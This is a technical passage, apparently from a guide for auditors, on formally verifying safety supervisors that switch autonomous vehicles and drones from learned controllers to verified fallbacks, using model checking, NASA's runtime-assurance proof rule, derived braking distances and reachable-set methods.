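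| Requirement | Meaning | Type | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| missionComplete | The vehicle keeps reaching its goals, or ends permanently in a safe stop or an emergency stop | Eventually | 136.0 s |
| stopInTheEnd | The speed always returns to zero at some point | Eventually | 38.1 s |
| allPathsKnown | The vehicle is at its goal only if the planners found all three paths | Safety | 10.0 s |
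| driveOnlyOnPaths | The vehicle passes the end of one path only if the next is known | Safety | 10.0 s |
| safeStop | A safe stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe-stop planner succeeded | Safety | 10.0 s |
| unsafeStop | An emergency stop happens only after an error, and only if the safe-stop planner failed | Safety | 10.0 s |
| failure | After an error, the vehicle makes a safe stop or, if that fails, an emergency stop | Eventually | 32.4 s |

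SPIN proved all seven properties. The researchers also had it check a property that should be false, that the vehicle never reaches its goal, and SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds. Any auditor can use this test to check a model for conflicting assumptions, which would have let SPIN "prove" the false property too.

The proofs depend on models of the other components. Krook and colleagues assume that each path planner answers every request with success or failure, that the vehicle can stop at the end of a path, that the safe-stop planner can stop the vehicle unless it has failed, and that the emergency brake always works. A learned path planner might break the first assumption by never answering, which could leave the supervisor waiting indefinitely. A timer that treats a missing answer as a failure would make the assumption true for any planner. Designers can often replace "eventually"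 in a requirement with a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

An auditor should also compare each formula with the sentence it is meant to express. The sentence for the last requirement covers any error, but its formula covers only sensor failures. The printed formula for safeStop lists the possible errors, joined by "or", and then adds "and the safe-stop planner succeeded" without brackets around the list. Under the usual rule that "and" binds more tightly than "or", this formula would accept a safe stop after a sensor failure even if the planner had not succeeded. This may only be a misprint, and the researchers' published code would show whether it is.

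Krook and colleagues also tested the vehicle with a simulated GPS failure during a drive, both in simulation and on the road, and it stopped beside the road both times. The supervisor guarantees only that the safe-stop planner starts when it should. If that planner finds no trajectory, the emergency brake will probably stop the vehicle in a traffic lane. They acknowledge this weakness and add that the other components are typically harder to verify than the supervisor.

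### Simultaneous events

*Proving the Shalls* applies model checking to the mode logic of a flight-guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and computes corrections. The mode logic decides which kind of guidance is active, such as holding a heading or following an approach path. The system was not a product, but the researchers had designed it to be as large and complex as one. Their model had 41 inputs and 16 connected state machines. They translated all 281 requirements into temporal logic by hand, and the model checker NuSMV could check them in less than an hour on an ordinary computer of the time.

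The checks revealed errors that simulation had missed, including ways for two modes to be active at once, or for none to be active when one had to be. One class of errors arose when several inputs changed in the same step, for example when a pilot pressed a switch just as the system picked up a navigation signal. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch always selects heading mode, but another event at the same moment could override the switch. Miller and colleagues ranked the input events by priority, with up to eleven levels, and changed the requirement to exclude cases where a higher-priority event occurs. They believe that without model checking they could not have convinced themselves that the result was safe.

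*Bridging the Gap Between Model-Based Development and Model Checking* (Miller, 2009) describes a similar check on an actual product, the FCS 5000 flight control system for business and regional jets. An early version of its mode logic had 36 modes and 488 transitions, and the check uncovered 26 errors. The model checker found 17. Engineers noticed the other nine while translating the requirements into a model or inspecting the design to write properties, so having to be precise accounted for much of the benefit.

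Priorities caused the same trouble in a later study of planetary rovers. In *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, Hejase, Katis and Mavridou checked 196 requirements for software that coordinates a team of mapping rovers. Of these, 95 described transitions between modes, and this group failed at first. In one counterexample, a rover had finished mapping a segment and should have transmitted the data, but at the same moment a higher-priority event signalled that the whole zone was complete and sent the rover to its relay position instead. The requirements did not account for such priorities, and they used inputs from the previous step where the software uses current ones. After Hejase and colleagues corrected both points, the checker proved the requirements.

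In the heading-switch and rover examples, the engineers changed the requirement to fit the machine. This is legitimate if the original wording was careless, but an auditor should review every exception added this way. For the rover, the auditor would ask whether the last segment's data still gets transmitted. For a supervisor, the auditor would reject "brake when the gap is too small, unless a higher-priority event occurs" until someone had listed those events and shown each to be harmless.

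Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, point out that a counterexample can come from a wrong property, a wrong model or a flawed design. They studied ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for autonomous drones, in which the highest-priority module gets control when several try to take it. They modelled three of its components and let the time to the next waypoint vary freely. Even with this small model, they were able to identify a known fault and propose a repair. They fixed the length of the flight plan at six, so the results strictly cover only plans of that length. They argue that the logic does not depend on the length, but an auditor would have to check that argument separately.

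### Model checking compared with testing

One of the largest applications was the window manager of the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system made by Rockwell Collins. The window manager decides which information appears on which screen and must keep the most critical information visible if a component fails. Its five parts each had between 9.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> reachable states. Engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. (Other accounts give 573 or 593 properties, but the counts for the five parts add up to 563.) By the end of the project, the developers were running the checks several times a day. Miller (2012) reports in *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that no errors had appeared in the field.

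This shows that the method finds many errors in real mode logic, but it can't show how many of them ordinary testing would have found, because no second team tested the same design. A US Air Force project made that comparison on a Lockheed Martin drone's redundancy logic, which decides which of three sensors to trust. Two teams received the same model and requirements and did not communicate. One team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors by model checking, while the other wrote tests and found none.

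One of the errors was that all three sensors shared one counter for consecutive disagreements. The logic was supposed to reject a sensor only after it had disagreed with the other two for several readings in a row. But if sensor A disagreed until just before the limit and sensor B then disagreed once, the logic declared B faulty. A tester would have noticed the error only by trying this sequence. The fix was to give each sensor its own counter. Supervisors often use similar counters to ignore brief disturbances, so an auditor should check them for the same error.

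The "12 to 0" result overstates the advantage of model checking. Miller, Whalen and Cofer note that the testing was not comprehensive, and Lockheed Martin rated none of the 12 errors as able to affect flight safety. Three of the errors concerned requirements that the software did not yet implement, two led to changes in the requirements, and one was redundant.

Published accounts also disagree about how much effort each method took. The 2010 article gives the testing team "almost half as much time" as the model-checking team, which would make testing the faster method. Miller had written "almost half again as much" in 2009. The 2012 slides attribute 60% of the total effort to testing and 40% to model checking, and Cofer, Whalen and Miller report in *ERCIM News* that model checking took one-third less time. The last three figures all imply that testing took about 1.5 times as long as model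 checking, so the 2010 article probably omitted the word "again". However, these accounts share authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The figure also leaves out the time each team spent on the one-time work of adapting its tools. Whalen and colleagues recorded 399.8 hours for the model-checking team, but a new project would have to repeat only about 130 of them. A first audit with unfamiliar tools could therefore take much longer than the comparison implies. Later checks can be quick. When Lockheed Martin supplied a modified version with ten more requirements, the team needed about eight hours to check it and traced six failed properties to a single error.

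Model checking works less well on heavy arithmetic than on mode logic. The project's second phase examined the software that computes control-surface commands for a similar drone. The model checker couldn't handle decimal numbers directly, so the engineers converted them to integers, which lost precision. They found five errors but could not have proved that there were no others.

### Whether the operator can tell the mode

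Mode logic can satisfy every property about switching and still mislead the operator. Mode confusion occurs when operators believe that a system is in a different mode from the actual one, or don't understand how it behaves in its current mode. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% of respondents had accidentally selected a wrong mode. A safety driver faces a similar risk if the panel shows "automatic driving" both when the network drives and when the fallback brakes. The driver may see a clear road and not understand why the vehicle keeps slowing down.

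Joshi and colleagues used the flight-guidance model to search for causes of such confusion. They tried to prove a claim they expected to be false, for example that the system can enter a certain mode only in the ways already on their list. Each failed proof revealed a missing way, which they added before trying again. For the default mode that controls the aircraft's roll, they began with 19 known ways in and found two more that people familiar with the design had missed.

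The same approach can reveal hidden modes, which change how the system responds but don't appear on the display. In the flight-guidance model, pressing one switch could turn off the mode indicators or leave them on, depending partly on a copilot-side setting that the pilot could see only by looking at the copilot's display. An auditor can look for hidden modes by checking, for each button, whether the operator has enough information to predict its effect.

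Joshi and colleagues also proved that any two different combinations of modes produce different displays. CTL can't express this property, because it compares two arbitrary states that need not follow one another, so they used a theorem prover, a program that helps a person construct a proof. For a supervisor with only a few modes, the auditor can list each mode beside its display and look for duplicates. Either method shows only that the displays differ, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether a busy operator notices the difference.

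### When enough properties have been checked

A model checker checks only the properties it is given. Miller, Whalen and Cofer acknowledge that engineers have many objective measures of how thoroughly tests cover a program, but that no equivalent seemed to exist for sets of properties. In their experience, checking a few properties finds some errors and checking more finds more. The number of properties is a poor guide to how many errors remain. In the window manager, the part with the fewest properties (43) had 56 of the 98 errors, while the part with the most (169) had 10. The part with 43 properties was also by far the largest, which may explain some of the difference.

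To cover the design systematically, Hejase and colleagues wrote a requirement for every default mode, transition, triggering event and list of output settings in the rover software. This makes it hard to overlook an element of the design. But the requirements and the state machine came from the same breakdown of the mission, so if that breakdown omits a transition to the fallback, both will omit it and every check will pass. The auditor therefore needs some properties from an independent source, such as a hazard analysis written without reference to the mode table.

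Another rough test is to insert faults into the model on purpose and see whether any property fails. Suppose the auditor of the following vehicle has checked only the two formulas given earlier, for the switch to braking and for the reachability of the fallback. If the auditor now deletes the restart guard, so that the network takes over as soon as the vehicle has stopped, both formulas still hold. Neither covers restarting, and the auditor has to add a third:

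AG((*stopped* ∧ ¬*clear*) → AX *stopped*).

The property to check is that, in every reachable state, a stopped vehicle stays stopped if the gap is too small to restart. Repeating this for every guard and priority shows which parts of the existing logic no property covers. It can't reveal a needed mode or guard that the designers left out.

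## Proving a bound that holds for any learned controller

To tell whether a guard brakes in time, an auditor needs a proof that includes the plant's equations of motion and holds whatever the network does. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have published a rule for building such proofs. It splits the claim that a supervised system is always safe into three smaller claims, none of which depends on how the network works.

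### The NASA proof rule

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, write the supervised system as a hybrid program, a short program in which some steps are ordinary instructions and others are equations of motion. It has five ingredients:

- α: the plant moving under the learned controller
- β: the plant moving under the fallback controller
- *S*: the safety property, which must always hold
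- *M*: the permission condition, which must hold at a check for the learned controller to act
- τ: the longest time between two checks

The guard for switching to the fallback is therefore "not *M*". The whole system is

((?*M*; *m*<sub>τ,M</sub>(α)) ∪ (?¬*M*; β))<sup>∗</sup>.

A question mark denotes a test, and a run continues past it only if the condition holds. The term *m*<sub>τ,M</sub>(α) is the monitored version of α. It tests *M*, lets the plant move under the learned controller for at most τ seconds, and repeats. The symbol ∪ means a choice between two branches, and the star repeats everything inside the brackets any number of times. Together, if *M* holds, the network controls the plant until the next check. Otherwise the fallback controls it, and in either case the cycle then repeats.

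The aim is to prove that *S* holds at the end of every run. A run may end at any moment, so this covers every moment along the way too. To get there, the designer chooses one more condition, *G*, which describes the states in which the fallback can safely take over. Slagel and colleagues then require three proofs:

| Obligation | What the designer has to prove | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The system starts in a safe state, and *M* or *G* holds there | Γ ⊢ *S* ∧ (*M* ∨ *G*) |
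| Learned controller | From a safe state, every monitored run of the learned controller stays safe and ends in a state where *M* or *G* holds | *S* ⊢ [*m*<sub>τ,M</sub>(α)](*S* ∧ (*G* ∨ *M*)) |
| Fallback | From any state where *G* holds, the fallback keeps the plant safe however long it runs | *G* ⊢ [β<sup>∗</sup>]*S* |

Here Γ stands for whatever the designer knows about the starting state, ⊢ means "implies", and [α]*P* means that *P* holds after every run of α.

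The fallback obligation holds exactly when every state in *G* belongs to the recoverable set *R*. *G* can be smaller than *R*, and a designer can often make the fallback proof easier by choosing a smaller *G*. This makes the proof for the learned controller harder, because its runs must then end in a smaller set of states.

Slagel and colleagues stated the rule in PVS, a theorem prover, and proved it once for all systems of this form. A designer who uses it only has to prove the three obligations. PVS users can write their own shortcuts for common proof steps. According to *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2023), these shortcuts are built on the prover's own rules, so even a badly written one can't be used to prove a false statement.

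### Why the three obligations are enough

The argument is by induction over the steps of the program. A state is *covered* if it is safe and either *M* holds or the fallback could run from there for any length of time without breaking *S*.

The system starts in a covered state because the start obligation ensures that the initial state is safe and satisfies *M* or *G*. If only *G* holds, the fallback obligation ensures the remaining requirements for a covered state.

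Suppose the system is in a covered state when the supervisor checks *M*. If *M* holds, the network controls the plant until the next check. The learned-controller obligation guarantees that the network leaves the plant in a safe state where *M* or *G* holds, which is also a covered state. If *M* does not hold, the state is covered only because the fallback could run from it indefinitely. The fallback then runs for a while, and it could continue safely from whatever state it stops in, so that state is also covered. The program has no other kind of step, so every state it reaches is covered and therefore safe.

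The argument also holds if *M* becomes true again and the network resumes control, but a supervisor that returns control needs another rule for when to do so.

In the rule as printed, the learned-controller obligation starts from every safe state. Because the monitored program may repeat zero times, the obligation taken literally requires every safe state to satisfy *M* or *G*. A drone flying at 20 m/s, 11 metres behind a slow drone that it must stay 10 metres away from, is safe at that instant but satisfies neither. The induction needs the obligation only for states where both *S* and *M* hold, because the supervisor never starts the network in any other state. The printed obligation is stricter than necessary, which makes the rule harder to use but not unsound.

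The network appears only in α, as an unspecified function. In their first example, a vehicle approaching a wall, Slagel and colleagues write the learned controller's motion as *s*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *f*<sub>a</sub>, where *s* is the position, *v* is the speed and *f*<sub>a</sub> may be any positive acceleration up to a limit *A*. The designer has to prove the obligation for every such function. These include the network before and after retraining, and any sequence of random or malicious commands that respects the limit. The proof uses only the worst that any permitted function could do in τ seconds, so it never calculates what the function would output.

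In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) express this idea as a game. The controller normally plays against the environment, which chooses disturbances and delays. To state that a monitor is safe, they let the opponent make the controller's choices too, provided each choice passes the monitor. If the system stays safe even then, it will stay safe with any controller whose choices pass the monitor. They also require the monitor to permit at least one action at every decision, since otherwise the system could reach a state with no acceptable next step.

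### Deriving the switching distance

In a second 2024 paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the same team applied the rule to three operations with drones (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). In one of them, a drone follows another along a line. The gap *d* must stay above a minimum *D*. Both drones fly at speeds between *V*<sub>min</sub> and *V*<sub>max</sub>, and an unspecified learned controller sets the follower's speed. The fallback slows the follower at a rate *A* until it reaches *V*<sub>min</sub>, and then holds that speed. (For the road vehicle described earlier, *b* was the braking rate and *A* the full throttle.)

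An auditor can derive the right guard from first principles. In the worst case, the supervisor checks the gap when it is only just large enough, the follower is at top speed, and the lead drone is at its lowest speed. The gap then shrinks at *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>. This continues until the next check, which costs (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)τ. Braking takes another (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)/*A* seconds, during which the closing speed falls steadily to zero. Its average is half the initial value, so braking costs (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/(2*A*). At the end, *D* must still remain. The permission condition is therefore

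*d* > *D* + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)τ + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/(2*A*).

Suppose that *D* is 10 metres, the speeds lie between 5 and 20 m/s, and the follower can slow down at 3 m/s². The distance then consists of:

| Part of the distance | Check every 0.5 s | Check every 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap that must remain | 10 m | 10 m |
| Gap lost before the next check | 7.5 m | 1.5 m |
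| Gap lost while braking | 37.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Total | 55 m | 49 m |

Checking five times as often shortens the required distance by 6 metres. Checking even more often cannot reduce it below 47.5 metres, because a follower that starts braking immediately still needs that much.

The formula also gives the longest delay that a sensor's range allows. If the follower's sensor can detect the other drone only up to 50 metres away, the two fixed parts leave 2.5 metres for the delay, so τ must not exceed about 0.17 seconds. An auditor can compare that limit with the sensor's data sheet.

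To complete the proof, take as the handover condition *G*

*d* > *D* + (*v* − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/(2*A*),

where *v* is the follower's current speed. The start obligation holds if the drones begin more than 55 metres apart. For the learned controller, the gap can shrink by at most 7.5 metres before the next check, so more than 47.5 metres remain. That is safe, and it is enough for *G* at any speed the follower could have reached.

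The fallback obligation takes a little more work. Consider the quantity

*q* = *d* − (*v* − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/(2*A*),

which is the gap that would remain after braking if the lead drone flew as slowly as possible. Write *w* for the lead drone's actual speed. While the follower brakes, the gap changes at the rate *w* − *v*, and the squared term shrinks at the rate *v* − *V*<sub>min</sub>. Together,

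*q*′ = (*w* − *v*) + (*v* − *V*<sub>min</sub>) = *w* − *V*<sub>min</sub> ≥ 0.

So *q* never decreases during braking. It starts above *D*, and *d* is never smaller than *q*, so the gap stays above *D*. Once the follower has slowed to *V*<sub>min</sub>, the lead drone is at least as fast, so the gap can't shrink further.

This guard ignores the follower's current speed, so it requires 55 metres even when the follower is flying at 5 m/s. A guard that accounts for speed can let a slow vehicle come closer, but the proof then also needs a limit on acceleration, because the speed can rise between checks. The road vehicle's guard, *d* ≤ *v*²/(2*b*) + *m*, accounts for speed, but its mode table doesn't specify the check interval. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the engine adds at most 3 m/s², and the supervisor checks every half second. Starting at 20 m/s, the vehicle could reach 21.5 m/s and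 cover almost 10.4 metres before the next check. It would then need 46.2 metres to stop instead of 40. The margin *m* at 20 m/s must therefore be at least 16.6 metres, or about 3.2 metres if the supervisor checks ten times a second.

The team's other two drone examples combine the same kinds of distance. In one, a drone meets another aircraft head-on, for instance in the space between two rows of buildings, and the fallback moves it sideways. Covering a distance *D* sideways takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, and the two aircraft approach each other at up to 2*V*<sub>max</sub>, so the manoeuvre has to begin while they are still more than

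*D* + 2*V*<sub>max</sub>(τ + √(2*D*/*A*))

apart. With the numbers used above, this is about 133 metres for τ = 0.5 s and 117 metres for τ = 0.1 s. Delay costs more here than in the following example because the closing speed can reach 40 m/s instead of 15.

In the third example, a network flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circle. When the aircraft leaves the circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it to the centre. The ring around the circle must be wide enough for the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the widest turn. Slagel and colleagues choose the entire airspace, ring included, as the handover condition. As printed, this condition is too broad, because an aircraft at the outer edge and heading outwards would leave the airspace as soon as it began to turn. The ring width they calculate does work if the condition includes only aircraft that have flown at most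 one check interval beyond the circle.

### What "any controller" still assumes

The proof holds for any learned controller that stays within the limits the proof assumes. Those limits need evidence from outside the proof. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong and the guard stays at 55 metres.

| What changes | Distance the guard would need | Smallest gap with the guard at 55 m |
|---|---|---|
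| Nothing | 55 m | 10 m |
| The supervisor checks only once a second | 62.5 m | 2.5 m |
| The follower slows at 2 m/s² instead of 3 | 73.8 m | Collision |
| The network reaches 25 m/s | 86.7 m | Collision |
| The lead drone slows to 3 m/s and stays there | No distance is enough | Collision |

The last row differs from the others because the fallback never slows below 5 m/s. If the lead drone flies more slowly than that, the follower keeps gaining on it and eventually hits it, however early the fallback takes over. A larger margin can't prevent the collision, so the designer would need a different fallback, such as one that turns away.

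The proof's main assumption about the learned controller is a speed limit of 20 m/s. Something outside the network has to enforce this limit, such as the maximum power of the motors or a few lines of ordinary code that cap the commanded speed. Training the network to stay below 20 m/s is not enough, because the proof is supposed to hold even for networks that have learned badly. If code enforces the limit, that code becomes part of the trusted system, and the auditor has to check that the network cannot bypass it. A tailwind can also push a drone past 20 m/s over the ground, which is the speed the formula uses, even if the commanded speed never exceeds that figure.

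The time τ is easy to underestimate. The hybrid program applies the fallback the moment a check fails, but in a real machine the reading may already be old by then, the processor needs time to respond, and the motors need time to change speed. τ must include all of these delays. If the supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, the reading is 0.15 seconds old, and the brakes respond after another 0.25 seconds, the follower may keep flying at full speed for 0.5 seconds, and the guard needs 55 metres rather than 49.

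*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proves its results with delays and tolerances as parameters, so one proof covers all choices of their values. Designers can then often produce a monitor for a new system without a new proof, if changing the parameters is enough to describe that system faithfully. The auditor then only has to check a handful of measured numbers and whether the equations fit the system at all.

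The equations for the follower describe only two points on a straight line, and they assume that braking is always exactly as strong as planned and that the supervisor knows the gap perfectly. If the measured gap is 2 metres too long, the margin shrinks by 2 metres. Lin and Logsdon (2026) caution in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* that evidence about a model does not automatically carry over to the complete autonomous system. The failure of the one-step check on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot is a clear example. Slagel and colleagues state that their work does not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

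The program also keeps α and β strictly apart, so the proof does not cover interference through shared memory or processor time. The auditor has to rule out that interference separately.

### Re-deriving a printed formula

For the following drone, the copy of the paper that NASA has posted prints a different threshold from the one derived above:

*d* > *D* + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)*t*<sub>τ</sub> − (*A*/2)*t*<sub>τ</sub>², with *t*<sub>τ</sub> = τ + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)/*A*.

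This looks reasonable, because the sampling delay τ appears in the braking time. But if one substitutes *t*<sub>τ</sub> and multiplies out, the terms that contain (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)τ cancel, which leaves

*D* + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/(2*A*) − *A*τ²/2.

With the same numbers and τ = 0.5 s, the printed threshold is 47.1 metres instead of the derived 55. That is less than the 47.5 metres that a supervisor with no delay would need. The printed threshold also shrinks as τ grows, so a supervisor that checks less often could wait longer before intervening. Slagel and colleagues allow τ up to (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)/*A*, which is 5 seconds here. At that value, the printed threshold falls to 10 metres, while the derivation gives 122.5.

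Suppose the gap is just above 47.1 metres at a check, so the network continues. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the next check and by another 37.5 while the follower brakes, which leaves 2.1 metres instead of the required 10. This shortfall of about 7.9 metres does not depend on *D*, so the drones would collide if the designer had set *D* to 5 metres.

The expression gives the distance lost if the follower starts to brake immediately and then brakes for τ seconds longer than necessary, which is not the intended case. In those extra seconds the follower would fly more slowly than the lead drone, so the gap would widen again. The error may come from a missing term. Replacing *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub> with *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub> + *A*τ in the middle term gives 55.4 metres, which is sufficient.

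None of this shows that the machine-checked proof is wrong. PVS checks the formula in the proof files and cannot detect whether a typeset paper differs from them. But the upper limit on τ suggests more than a typing error. Slagel and colleagues report that they discovered this limit during the proof, and it is exactly the condition that keeps the printed threshold from falling below *D*. The threshold derived from first principles needs no such limit. If the files contain the printed formula, they must also contain a model or an assumption that the paper does not describe, or an unfinished proof. An auditor could settle the matter by checking NASA's PVS library for the definition of *M*, every assumption of the theorem, and whether each supporting proof is complete.

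Units offer another quick check. The printed handover condition for the same example compares a position with a time, and it does not mention the lead drone, although the fallback obligation is about the gap between the two. In the earlier paper, the vehicle approaching a wall may remain under the learned controller up to the position

(√(*A*(*W* − *D*)) − τ)²/2,

where *W* − *D* is the distance it may travel before it gets too close to the wall. The square root is a speed and τ is a time, so the subtraction makes no sense. With *W* − *D* = 50 metres, *A* = 3 m/s² and the value of τ that the paper specifies (about 4.1 seconds), the printed condition permits a speed of 12.2 m/s at 33.3 metres. Stopping from there takes 25 metres. The vehicle would come to rest at 58.3 metres, more than 8 metres too far, even if the fallback took over without any delay.

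Other teams have made such slips too. *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time* recounts the history of DPSS, an algorithm for perimeter surveillance by several vehicles. Its designers had published a proof with extensive simulations, and the work had collected almost 200 citations. Nearly ten years later, Davis and Humphrey ran a model checker on it and found a counterexample to a key step. A machine-checked proof can also fail to match the documents around it. SRI International (2025), the research institute that developed PVS, reports that even formally verified software often still contains alarming bugs, and it recommends aligning informal specifications with their formal counterparts before verification.

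A guard typically appears in at least three places: a design document, a proof file and the supervisor's code. An engineer who copied the printed threshold into the code would get 47.1 metres, whatever the proof file contains. The auditor should therefore derive the formula independently and compare all three versions with the result. If the full derivation is too long, the auditor can still usefully check the units, whether setting τ to zero leaves the plain braking distance, and whether the threshold rises with delay and falls with stronger brakes. The printed formula for the following drone passes the τ = 0 check but fails the delay check.

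### What a switch can and cannot bound

A proof of this kind establishes only *S*. A supervisor that never lets the network act would satisfy *S*, and so would a following drone that falls ten kilometres behind. A switch can enforce another requirement only if the supervisor can measure the relevant quantity, recognise an approaching violation in time, and rely on the fallback to prevent it.

| Requirement | Can a switch enforce it? | Why |
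|---|---|---|
| The gap stays above 10 m | Yes | The supervisor measures the gap, and braking preserves it |
| The drone keeps enough charge to fly home | Yes, with a suitable guard | The guard has to compare the charge with the distance home, and the fallback has to fly there |
| The drone completes its delivery | No | The fallback prevents collisions but can't carry out the task |
| The flight is smooth | Only in part | Ordinary code can limit each change of speed, but frequent small changes may still be unpleasant |
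| The drone does not film people in their homes | Only through a substitute | The supervisor measures position, so it can enforce a no-fly zone but can't recognise what the camera records |
| The network chooses a sensible route | No | Every route inside the permitted region is equally acceptable to the guard |

A bound that holds for any learned controller can't guarantee task success. The fallback can protect *S*, a condition that must never break, by doing less. But reaching a destination requires the right actions over a long period, and if the fallback could perform them, the machine would hardly need the network. ASTM's runtime-assurance standard for unmanned aircraft (2021) has a similarly limited goal, which is that the architecture should constrain flight behaviour to maintain an acceptable level of flight safety. A drone could meet that goal by always returning to base without delivering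 anything.

Designers can sometimes let a switch enforce a softer requirement by adding a variable that tracks it. A counter of hard braking events makes part of "comfort" measurable, and a running total of energy use does the same for waste. Each new variable needs its own guard and a fallback that can stop the total from rising. Hard braking can't be the fallback for the comfort counter, because it would add to the count.

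The design leaves the network's choices free inside the permitted region, which Kabra and colleagues regard as an advantage. Their *control envelope* is a family of safe control choices, from which a controller can select according to a secondary goal. For example, a train's software might guarantee the speed limit and then choose, within the envelope, the driving style that saves the most fuel. The same freedom allows a bad network to waste as much fuel as the speed limit permits, or to cause physical harm if *S* is too narrow. In the fixed-wing aircraft example, *S* requires only that the aircraft remain in its airspace, so flying into another aircraft inside the circle would not violate it.

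The fallback can also cause damage. Because the proof allows the network to issue any command, the auditor has to assume that the network might trigger the fallback at the worst possible moment and any number of times. For the following drone, the proof covers only the gap in front. Suppose a third drone flies 20 metres behind the follower at the same 20 m/s, and its pilot reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. When the follower slows to 5 m/s, the third drone needs 22.5 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the follower even though the follower's gap in front stays above 10 metres.

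## Computing the states from which the fallback can still recover

One formula describes the recoverable set *R* for a vehicle that brakes in a straight line. Such a formula rarely exists for machines that turn, slide or fly, so designers compute a set *G* that lies inside *R* and use it as the handover condition in NASA's proof rule.

An auditor has to check whether *G* contains any state outside *R*, because the fallback may then take over too late. The auditor also has to check whether *G* leaves out part of *R*, in which case the machine stays safe but the supervisor intervenes when it doesn't need to.

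### Energy-like functions

A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the fallback controls the plant. The designer picks a level *c* such that every state with *V* ≤ *c* is in the safe set *S*. A plant that starts below this level can't leave, because *V* would have to rise. The set *G* is then

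*G* = { *x* : *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* }.

Suppose a vehicle's fallback steers it back to the centre of its lane. Its sideways offset is *y* metres, its sideways speed is *s*, and the fallback produces the sideways acceleration *s*′ = −*y* − 2*s*. The safe set is |*y*| ≤ 1. A suitable function is

*V* = 1.5*y*² + *ys* + 0.5*s*².

Differentiating *V* and substituting *y*′ = *s* gives *V*′ = −(*y*² + *s*²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The largest offset on the curve *V* = *c* is √*c*, so the designer can choose *c* = 1.

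For linear equations of motion *x*′ = *Ax*, designers find such a function by choosing a positive definite matrix *Q*, solving *A*<sup>T</sup>*P* + *PA* = −*Q* for *P*, and setting *V* = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*. In the example, *Q* is the identity matrix. The calculation is quick, and the check on the running machine takes a few multiplications. For nonlinear systems, however, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to create a trusted fallback and switching rule.

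Even in the linear case, *G* can be much smaller than *R*. At the centre of the lane, the level set allows sideways speeds up to 1.41 m/s. But a vehicle that starts there with sideways speed *s*<sub>0</sub> follows the exact path *y* = *s*<sub>0</sub>*te*<sup>−*t*</sup>, and its largest offset is *s*<sub>0</sub>/*e*, so the fallback could recover from speeds up to 2.72 m/s. The level set also excludes a vehicle 0.9 metres from the centre with no sideways speed, although the fallback would bring it straight back.

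An auditor can recompute *V*′ from the fallback's code and find the largest offset on the level set. The auditor should also compare the fallback's commands with what the machine can deliver. The commanded acceleration reaches 3 m/s² in this level set, so if the tyres can provide only 2 m/s², the equation is wrong in part of *G* and *V* may rise there. For a nonlinear plant, the auditor needs a proof that *V* falls throughout the level set, since testing sample points could miss a region where it rises.

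### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a plant could reach from a set of starting states within a given time. It can include the effects of disturbances that vary within a range. Exact reachable sets usually have complicated shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. If the enclosure stays in the safe set, the plant also stays in the safe set.

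The enclosures can grow much faster than the true set. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Turning that box by 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original square, although the square has not grown. This growth, called the wrapping effect, makes long predictions pessimistic.

Jäger and colleagues used both methods for their delivery robot. They first computed a level set of an energy-like function close to the planned path. They then treated the whole range of offsets and headings as one cell and computed where the fallback could take the robot from there in 3.5 seconds. They kept the cell if every possible path stayed within 1 metre of the planned one and entered the level set. Otherwise, they split it and repeated the check on the pieces, to a maximum depth of ten. The kept cells form *G*.

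Without the level set at the end, the calculation would cover only 3.5 seconds, and the robot might leave the safe set a moment later. An auditor should check this end condition and confirm that all rounding enlarges the enclosures. Simulating the fallback from random states in the kept cells is a useful extra test, because a single violation disproves the result.

Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the set of all states from which at least one permitted control could keep the plant safe. In its standard form, it solves a differential equation on a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points, and an aircraft model with 16 variables needs 10<sup>32</sup>.

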